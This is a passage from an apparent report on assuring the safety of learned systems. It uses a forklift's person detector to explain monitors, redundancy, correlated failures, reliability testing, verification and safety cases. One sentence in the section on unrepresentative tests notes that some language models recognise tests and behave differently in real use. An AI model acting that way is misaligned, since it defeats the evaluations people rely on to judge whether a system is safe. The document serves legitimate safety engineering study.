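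These results are less impressive than they look, partly because Yang and Wang defined failure as the model breaking the rule that the monitor checks, which favours a high detection rate. In both runs that the monitor missed, the model had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the model must never label a real pedestrian a statue, but checking it requires knowing which objects are real pedestrians. That information is available in a simulator, but a monitor on the road would have to work it out. The same problem arises with the kneeling man in the forklift example, whose score stays at 0.02, so he never counts as a person and no rule about people applies to him.

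Another design surrounds a learned controller with several protective measures. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes the German research institute's work for the technology company Hitachi. A simulated robot arm learned by trial and error to carry a workpiece to a target while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The institute identified risks in the learned program and added measures for self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking. Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and combining them all raised it further.

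The arm also finished its task less often, because the protection sometimes intervened when the learned program would have acted safely anyway. Fraunhofer IKS considers the loss of productivity acceptable. It gives no percentages for either effect, so a buyer can't tell whether the arm would meet a safety target. The result does support combining measures that address different risks.

### Limits on speed and force

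A speed limit works even when every sensor has missed the person. If the loaded forklift weighs 2 tonnes, its kinetic energy, *mv*²/2, is 4,000 joules at 2 metres per second. Reducing the speed to 0.5 metres per second reduces the energy to 250 joules, a sixteenth as much. A device that cuts motor power above a set speed needs no information about people, and an engineer can test it with a stopwatch.

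At the lower speed, every trip takes four times as long, and the forklift can still crush someone against a rack. Limiting force can make contact with a light robot arm tolerable, but the loaded forklift needs about 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms, to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. A force limit low enough to prevent injury would therefore stop the forklift from doing its job.

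A designer has to limit hazardous movement without weakening the response to an emergency. In the Tempe car, Uber's limits on automatic braking applied even when the software had recognised an imminent collision. On the forklift, the limiter should restrict drive power, and restrict braking only as much as a raised load requires.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Developers can also add a program that raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training images. The National Academies recommend such a program for each learned component. The alarm might make the forklift slow down when a new kind of trolley appears or dirt covers part of the lens.

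Such a program usually compares the network's internal representation of the new image with its representations of familiar ones. The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" because they represent only what their training task required. If the forklift's network learned to tell people from pallets by a person's upright outline, it may represent a kneeling man and a stack of boxes in nearly the same way. The same gap in the training data would then cause the detector to miss him and the program to accept the image as familiar, so no alarm would sound.

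It is also hard to measure how well the alarm works. Once developers have collected images of something unfamiliar, they will usually want to train the detector on them, which makes it familiar. They can keep some groups out of training, such as all images of people on ladders, and check whether the alarm flags them as new. But the result applies to the unfamiliar things that appear after deployment only if those resemble the held-out group, and the National Academies point out that nobody can test this beforehand. Dietterich says that deep learning has brought major improvements in these methods over the past decade, but that none can guarantee to detect all novelty.

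A learned monitor is therefore useful as an extra trigger for slowing down. But it can't provide the low failure rate that the detector lacks, because its developers would need the same kind of evidence for the monitor as for the detector, including evidence about situations they hadn't thought of.

### When there is no safe state

Handing over to a fallback is safe only if the fallback is safe at that moment. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs for signalling in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing, because the crew had procedures for landing without it. In both cases the designers could choose a safe response in advance, without knowing which program would be wrong.

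Stopping is usually safe for the forklift, though not if hard braking would drop a raised load on someone. It is less clearly safe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Freezing the controls of Kletz's reactor was also a fallback, and it was dangerous just after the reactant had gone in. A fallback needs its own hazard analysis for every stage of operation at which the monitor might use it.

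Where stopping isn't safe, Yang and Wang suggest switching to a simpler backup controller or continuing with reduced performance, such as a lower speed and a longer following distance. Sometimes neither is possible. If the conventional controller on NASA's F-15 can't fly the aircraft after damage, switching back to it doesn't help, so the neural network has to work. The case for using the network then depends on the evidence that it works and on how much worse the outcome would be without it.

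### The forklift's back-up

Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of encounters and the company counts on the scanner to catch them. To keep to the limit of 1 miss in 20,000 encounters, the share of the detector's misses that the scanner may also miss is

(1/20,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/200.

If the brakes and wiring use up a fifth of the allowance, as assumed earlier, the figure tightens to 1 in 250. Either way, two devices with modest targets replace one detector that would be allowed to miss only 1 encounter in 25,000. The detector is now part of the safety function and belongs at level A1, since the company relies on it for 99 encounters in 100. But a miss rate of 1 in 100 is far easier to demonstrate.

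The calculation assumes that the scanner is no more likely to fail when the detector has just failed. Let *e* be the number of encounters per hour, *m* the detector's miss rate, *β* the share of its misses whose cause also defeats the scanner, and *q* the scanner's failure rate in the remaining cases. The rate of serious hits is then

*e* × *m* × [*β* + (1 − *β*)*q*].

With *e* and *m* both at 1/100, *q* at 1/200 and no shared causes, this gives the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 5 per cent of the detector's misses share a cause with the scanner, those misses alone produce

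0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ hits per hour,

which is ten times the target. A fleet of 50 forklifts would seriously hit someone about once a year instead of once in ten years. A better scanner hardly helps. Cutting *q* to 1 in 2,000 leaves the rate at ten times the target, because *q* has no effect on the shared causes.

Several things could defeat both devices. Steam or dust can obscure the camera's view and scatter the laser beam. A collision can knock both devices out of line if they share a bracket. A person may step out from behind a rack too close for either device to act in time. The company can reduce these causes with separate brackets and power supplies, but the person behind the rack needs another kind of protection. A speed limit of 0.5 metres per second near the ends of aisles would let the forklift stop within 40 centimetres. A bumper that cuts the power on contact also works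 in steam, but it acts only after the forklift has touched someone.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to avoid common-cause failures in software through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs can form a very reliable system.

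In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Working separately from the same specification, each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

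The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. To find how often two or more should fail together by chance, let *pᵢ* be the failure rate of program *i*. Then

*P*₀ = Π(1 − *pᵢ*) and *P*₁ = Σ *pᵢ* Π(1 − *pⱼ*), with the second product over all *j* other than *i*,

are the chances that no program fails and that exactly one fails. The expected number of shared failures is 1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁). Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts it at 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, and on two inputs eight of the programs failed together.

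Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, including programs from different universities. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. People working separately can make the same mistake because they all find the same part of the problem difficult.

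Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method may still help, but less than calculations that assume independent failures suggest. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems require.

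AI coding agents have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1980s specification to agents from five suppliers, using three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs drew a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs, although Brazendale and Lloyd had suggested writing software in two languages to avoid shared design faults.

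Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The starting average was high partly because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting works well when only one version is poor, but it is much less effective against a mistake that most versions share.

### Neural networks that fail together

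Evidence suggests that two detectors trained by different companies would not fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights. Even among the most diverse classifiers, errors had a correlation of about 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together.

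If two detectors have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). If each misses 1 per cent of encounters and their misses are independent, both miss 1 encounter in 10,000. With *r* = 0.6, both miss about 1 in 166. The second detector then misses about 60 per cent of the people the first one missed, but the forklift's back-up is allowed to miss only 0.5 per cent of them.

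The experiments used small images of letters, digits and everyday objects, so the 0.60 doesn't transfer directly to a warehouse. Gottschalk and colleagues could train the correlation down to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks views from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match the benefit of independence. This favours backing up the camera with a laser scanner rather than a second camera model, but it doesn't justify assuming that the camera and scanner are independent.

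Newer and larger models still share errors. *From Seeing to Reporting*, published in October 2026, tested models that interpret both images and text on clicking the right point in an image. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) gives the share of each model's errors in which a second attempt agreed on the same wrong point:

| Model | Second attempt by the same model | Second attempt by a different model |
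|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |

Asking a different model catches more errors than asking the same one twice. In a stricter comparison, checking GPT-6.1's answers against another model's exposed 14 of 23 errors, while asking GPT-6.1 again exposed only 4. Nine errors still went undetected with the other model, and 23 errors are too few to estimate a precise rate. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures of how reliably several object detectors work as a group. With these, a buyer could ask for a figure for the whole group instead of multiplying the individual miss rates.

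### Why advice is harder to bound than motion

The forklift's back-ups measure distance, speed or contact. The scanner and limiter work regardless of why the vehicle is moving or where it is going. But harm from advice depends on what the words mean and who acts on them. "Take 20 milligrams a day" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, and no instrument can detect the difference from the sentence.

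Yang and Wang suggest monitors for other fields, none of which have been tested yet. In their examples, a separate device can check that a drone stays inside a permitted area or that a trading program does not exceed a set exposure over five minutes. Their rule for a chest X-ray model is harder to check independently because it applies only if the image shows signs of a nodule, which is what the model is meant to detect.

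When a language model's output goes to a machine, designers can put the barrier at the machine. An infusion pump can reject any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever text led to the request, and Doshi and colleagues proposed similar limits on an agent's tools. Such a limit catches gross errors but not a dose below the maximum that is wrong for the patient. If a person acts on the model's advice, their own judgement may be the only barrier. Refusing to answer isn't always safe, for example when someone asks what to do about a suspected poisoning.

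Developers often use a second language model to check the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A reviewer who looked only for disagreement would miss many of these errors. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

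Calculation problems gave a somewhat better result. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results on 500 problems, and argues that combining models could make a system more robust. Combining them may well improve average accuracy, but a safety back-up needs far lower correlations, and better models may not provide them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, the more accurate ones were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. A company that replaces both its adviser and its checker with better models may therefore see fewer errors, but its checker may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

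## Testing and how much confidence it can give

The forklift's brake is allowed to miss 1 encounter in 20,000, and a detector backed up by a laser scanner is allowed to miss 1 in 100. Before the company relies on either figure, someone has to run tests and decide what a good result proves. Smaller figures take more testing to confirm, and testing for the strictest targets in engineering would take too long to be practical.

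### How long a clean test has to last

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is

*P* = exp(−*λT*).

A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that the rate is zero, but can rule out high rates. To rule out a rate *λ* with 95 per cent confidence, the test has to last so long that a system with that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

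exp(−*λT*) ≤ 0.05, so *λT* ≥ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so *T* ≥ 3/*λ*.

The same reasoning works for separate demands. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true fraction is no higher than *p*, the tester needs about 3/*p* successes and no failures, or about 4.6/*p* for 99 per cent confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives tables of both for engineers who apply IEC 61508.

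The company will tolerate 5 serious hits per 10 million hours, so the forklift would have to run for 3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 6 million hours without one. At 4,000 hours a year, that would take 1,500 years for one vehicle or 30 years for a fleet of 50. In terms of encounters, the forklift would need 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 without a miss, which sounds more manageable because developers can stage encounters on a test track. At one every two minutes, these would take 2,000 hours, about a year of working days.

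Passing such a test is harder than meeting the target. A brake that just meets the target, missing 1 encounter in 20,000, would miss three in 60,000 on average and have only a 5 per cent chance of missing none. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 1 in 570,000. If the tester decides in advance to allow one miss, the test needs about 95,000 encounters.

The requirement for each posture increases the testing needed. The detector may miss no more than 1 in 25,000 encounters with kneeling people, so the developers need 75,000 such encounters without a miss, and 375,000 across all five postures. If kneeling people make up 1 encounter in 50, a fleet in ordinary service would need 3.75 million encounters to produce 75,000 with kneeling people.

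Adding the scanner greatly reduces the testing the detector needs. Demonstrating a limit of 1 miss in 100 takes only 300 encounters without a miss. But the scanner must then miss no more than 1 in 200 of the people the detector misses, and showing that takes 600 detector misses in which the scanner detects the person every time. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, the developers would need 60,000 encounters to collect 600 misses, as many as they would need to test the whole brake directly. They can save time by finding the detector's misses in recorded images and restaging those scenes for the scanner, provided the restaged scenes reproduce any dust, steam or awkward angle in the originals.

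### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a much stricter target for its most critical equipment, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing that equipment meets this target takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One such system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

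Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system may be testable if it rarely receives an input and testers can exercise it much faster than real time. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.32 years instead of 1.14 million years. The forklift's brake can also be tested faster than real time, since a two-minute staged encounter replaces 100 hours of driving. A flight control system can't be sped up this way because it handles ten or more inputs every second.

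When developers fix each fault as it appears, reliability improves more and more slowly, which limits the confidence they can gain by projecting the improvement forward. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed failures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be fixed early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In some large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the tester can't put a limit on how bad it might be without running the repaired program, or the retrained detector, for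 a long time.

Targets have nevertheless become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini's twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), compares two British nuclear protection systems. The one at Sizewell B was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10 million demands, and the one proposed for a later reactor, the UK EPR, on at most 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching improvement in the ability to check such claims.

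### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three ignores anything known about the system before the test. An engineer who has read the design and knows the maker's record might reasonably want to use that knowledge. Bayesian statistics allows this by starting from a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updating it with the results. The 95 per cent is then the probability that the system meets its target, given everything the assessor knows, whereas in the rule of three it is the probability that the test would have exposed a system that misses its target.

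Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 how much difference this makes. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they found that the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*R* = *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀).

If the forklift has run for 1,000 hours without a serious collision, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would need to have seen a billion already. Prior knowledge helps only if it is very strong. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to be almost as confident of the million hours before the test as after it.

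Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether a development method's record could justify such a belief. If a method has produced a good enough product in all *n* of its past projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent, and 18 out of 18 give 95 per cent. Few companies have 18 comparable products, and someone would have had to check that each one met its target. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they estimated that the improvement is not dramatic.

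An assessor also has to express beliefs as a complete probability distribution, which usually means choosing a convenient formula. When the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice by requiring only a partial description of the assessor's beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for self-driving cars in which the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and the lowest rate that current technology could achieve. The method searches all the distributions that fit these statements for the one that gives the lowest final confidence, and reports that confidence.

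For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to describe. If the system meets its goal, it only just meets it. If it doesn't, its failure rate lies just above the required limit *p*, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* clean demands, the confidence that the rate is within *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Take the forklift with both detector and scanner. The limit *p* is 1 in 20,000. Suppose that the developers aimed for 1 miss in 200,000, and that the scanner's simple design and long record make the company fairly confident of having achieved it. The number of clean encounters needed for 95 per cent confidence depends on how confident:

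| Confidence before testing that the brake misses no more than 1 in 200,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65,400 |
| 80% | 34,600 |
| 90% | 16,600 |

The earlier evidence reduces the 60,000 encounters needed by more than 25,000 if it justifies 80 per cent confidence, but not at all if it justifies only 50 per cent. If the company claimed 80 per cent when the evidence justified only 50, its 34,600 clean encounters would support 83 per cent confidence, not 95.

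A single miss greatly reduces the guaranteed confidence. Assume that no brake of this kind could do better than 1 miss in a million. If one of the 34,600 encounters ends in a miss, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95 per cent to about 30, well below the 80 the company started with. The fall is so large because the worst-case distribution includes only extremely good brakes and brakes just over the limit, and a miss is much more likely from the latter.

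Similar calculations for self-driving cars led *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) to conclude that high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free test miles needed to a feasible number. For a nuclear protection system, assessors can justify such confidence by arguing that a short, thoroughly checked program may contain no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for self-driving cars, because nobody expects their learned software to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying instead on the simple monitors and emergency stops around the learned parts, because developers can check these safeguards by conventional means. Prior confidence in the forklift likewise comes almost entirely from its scanner.

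The records must also be detailed enough for the calculation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor whose log shows that it failed but not how. They found that an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the forklift, a log like this would not distinguish needless stops from failures to detect people, so the forklift's log should record the type of each failure from the first day.

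### What industry relied on instead

Aviation engineers could not test software for the 342,000 years needed to establish its failure rate, so they stopped requiring a figure and relied on rigorous development instead. According to Pai, their guidance assigns each function a development assurance level based on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Higher levels require developers to specify, review and test more rigorously.

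IEC 61508 is less consistent. It sets a target failure rate for a safety function, and part of that target applies to the software, but Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard doesn't require evidence that the software meets its part. It recommends development methods instead, including statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

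Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose the forklift's controller contains the rule "if a person is ahead and the speed is above 0.5 metres per second, brake". Statement coverage requires a test in which the brake command runs. Branch coverage also requires a test in which it doesn't. The strictest common form, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for this rule: one with both conditions true, one with only the person missing, and one with only the speed too low. A rule with ten conditions would need about 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

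Measuring coverage reveals code that no test has reached but, like traceability, it can't show that the specification was right. Kletz's reactor program, for example, could have passed its tests with full coverage.

The usual objection to these safety practices is that no one knows what failure rate they achieve. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that engineers who depend on IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) implies about a system's dependability. They found little hard evidence that the practices improve the chances of success. Nobody even kept count of how often a "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false.

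Some defenders of the practice, whom Littlewood and Strigini respect, reject probabilities for design faults altogether. They think that demanding a number wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others accept the objection but conclude that the aviation authorities were right not to ask for a demonstration of one failure in a billion hours, since nobody can provide it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case, and that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

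Littlewood and Strigini themselves give the best defence of rigorous process. Reviews, coding rules and proofs aim to remove faults, so they are evidence that a program has none, and a program with no faults meets any target, be it 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. This argument makes sense for a scanner's stop logic of a few hundred lines, but it doesn't help with a detector that everyone expects to make mistakes. For the detector, careful development would have to support a particular miss rate above zero, and no data connect the two. Careful work on the training images is still worthwhile because it prevents known mistakes, but its effect on the miss rate has to be measured by testing.

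### Coverage and proof for a neural network

Engineers learn almost nothing about the detector from code coverage, because the decisions that matter depend on its weights, and one photograph of an empty aisle runs nearly every line of its program.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed a substitute called neuron coverage. A neuron is a small unit of the network that adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a chosen threshold. Pei and colleagues used it to guide a search for new test images, which found thousands of wrong answers. But the search also looked for images on which several networks disagreed, so its success doesn't show that coverage helped. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that tests generated to raise coverage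 exposed fewer defects and looked less natural. A supplier's report of 95 per cent neuron coverage therefore gives the buyer little information about how the network handles kneeling people.

Mathematical proof can give more confidence than testing, because it can cover every input in a range without running them one by one. The simplest method follows a range of values through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where pixel *a* may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel *b* from 0.1 to 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the final score. If that whole range is above the braking threshold, the forklift brakes for every image in the set.

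These ranges grow wider with each layer, and soon they may include both answers. The program then splits the problem into the case where a neuron's result is positive and the case where it is negative, since the network's non-linear step handles the two differently. Each split can double the number of cases, so thirty splits can produce about a billion. This is why proofs take so much computation in larger networks.

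In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 neurons, with about 13,000 weights compared with 20 million in the forklift's detector. A condition such as "the other aircraft is far away and much slower" is also easy to write as limits on those five inputs, while "person" is not easy to write as limits on the detector's inputs.

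Image networks have proved much harder to verify. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers compare the best verification tools on small data sets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet has the most detailed images of the three, at 64 by 64 pixels, and the forklift's camera image has 75 times as many pixels. Even medium-sized networks for these data sets were a challenge, and the report put verification orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use. Its assessment draws on a 2023 competition, so the limits have probably moved since. The report also calls it "not feasible" to scale up existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models and similar general-purpose models.

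A proof that small pixel changes won't alter the system's output also covers less than a buyer might assume. For the forklift, it might guarantee that the system will still detect a man in a particular photograph despite a little sensor noise, but not that it will detect him when he turns his head. Changes in weather and lighting often can't be described simply in terms of pixels, so researchers have begun to train generative models to imitate them and then prove properties over the imitations. Those proofs apply to real conditions only as far as the imitations are accurate.

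Networks also often lack the stability that developers want to prove. The National Academies found that accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, which measures how well image classifiers resist small changes chosen to fool them. No tool can prove that an answer is stable when it isn't. The National Academies concluded that, in practice, verification of learned components has to fall back on testing.

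### Measuring safety on the road

Cars offer the best chance of measuring a learned system's safety directly, because they travel so far and human drivers provide a baseline. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no worse, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

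Testing a claim about the rate of less severe crashes takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles without an injury. No real fleet will drive that far without one, but once a number of crashes have occurred, analysts can compare rates instead of waiting for that many injury-free miles.

By 2020 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, as Zhao and colleagues record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study, cover the company's driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared it with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles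 at intersections:

| Intersection crashes between vehicles | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent. This is much stronger evidence about a learned driving system than any test track could provide, and the intervals are narrow enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

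Waymo employees wrote the study, and the company supplied the mileage. The human baseline depends on reported crashes, and people don't report every minor injury, so analysts have to estimate the rest. Counts of airbag deployments depend less on whether people choose to report them, so the 91 per cent figure is the more reassuring of the two. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it and still do worse than a careful driver.

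Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence. Waymo also updated its software and entered new areas during those years, so the total mixes different versions, and a statistical model with one constant crash rate fits it only roughly. Zhao and colleagues accept such a model as a first approximation when simple safety systems keep the overall rate steady. They warn against the common shortcut of extending the falling trend in how often human drivers take over from the software and treating the result as evidence of safety.

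A forklift maker with 5,000 vehicles in service could do something similar, since it would log 20 million hours a year and pass 6 million in under four months. But at the tolerated rate, three people would have been hit and seriously injured by the time it reached 6 million hours. Road fleets face the same problem and deal with it partly by putting trained people behind the wheel until the evidence improves, although the operator in the Tempe car was a poor safeguard.

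### When the test does not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical in both, not just similar. Their example is industrial software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A certain combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maker's operating records don't contain that combination, because nobody uses the mode in production. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, despite a failure-free record on nearly the same inputs.

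A learned detector can have many such weak spots, and nobody has a list of them. Suppose the forklift passes its 60,000 encounters, and the staff then get reflective jackets that the detector misses one time in ten. If only 1 encounter in 2,000 involves such a jacket, those encounters alone use up the allowance of 1 miss in 20,000. If 1 encounter in 100 does, the miss rate is 20 times the limit. The test result was correct for the warehouse where the developers obtained it, but it no longer applies after a distribution shift too small for most managers to notice.

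Staged tests have a related weakness. If 60 volunteers each walk in front of the forklift 1,000 times, the developers have 60,000 encounters but only 60 people's ways of walking. A fault that affects one worker in 200 could easily affect none of them. The rule of three requires each encounter to be drawn independently from those that occur in the warehouse, and repeats with the same person are not independent. Simulation produces encounters even faster. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that, once computing power no longer limits the number of tests, confidence is limited instead by doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the results.

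Judging test results is harder than it sounds. Ladkin and Littlewood require testers to catch every failure, because a single overlooked failure can invalidate a claim based on having seen none. If the forklift fails to detect a person who then steps aside in time, the failure goes unnoticed unless someone reviews the video. It is also difficult to judge whether a stop was needless, because stopping changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors of self-driving cars use logs to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The reconstruction depends on a model of how everyone else would have moved, so the failure count is partly an estimate.

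Some dependencies don't appear in the logs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer was certain it didn't use satellite positioning and had tried to ensure that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Failure-free operation with a good satellite signal would not have revealed this dependency, however long it lasted.

A language model's training text may contain the test questions and answers, so a high score can reflect memorization. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, so even results on realistic questions may not predict what they will do in real use.

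Developers can also spoil a good test by using it too often. Suppose they train 20 detectors that each miss 1 encounter in 20,000, and test each one on its own set of 60,000 encounters. Each detector has a 5 per cent chance of recording no misses, so the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the supplier shows the buyer only that detector's result, it will seem to give 95 per cent confidence when it gives very little. Reusing a single test set does similar harm, because each round of changes fits the detector more closely to those encounters. A buyer should ask how many versions the supplier tried, and keep some test encounters that the supplier has never seen.

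## Arguing that the system is safe and having it checked

By the time the forklift is ready for sale, its developers have a hazard analysis, a specification, several data sets and many test results. Engineers use these in a safety case to argue that the forklift is safe enough for a particular warehouse, because none of them shows this by itself. Someone who did not build the system then checks the argument.

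Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of element in a common format. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than 1 person in 100". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Developers break large claims into smaller ones until evidence supports each one, and often draw the result as a diagram.

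People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework for AI that offered evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no reasoning to link the two. Similarly, a buyer learns little from 300 staged encounters without a miss until someone explains why those encounters resemble the ones in the buyer's aisles.

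### A short case for the forklift

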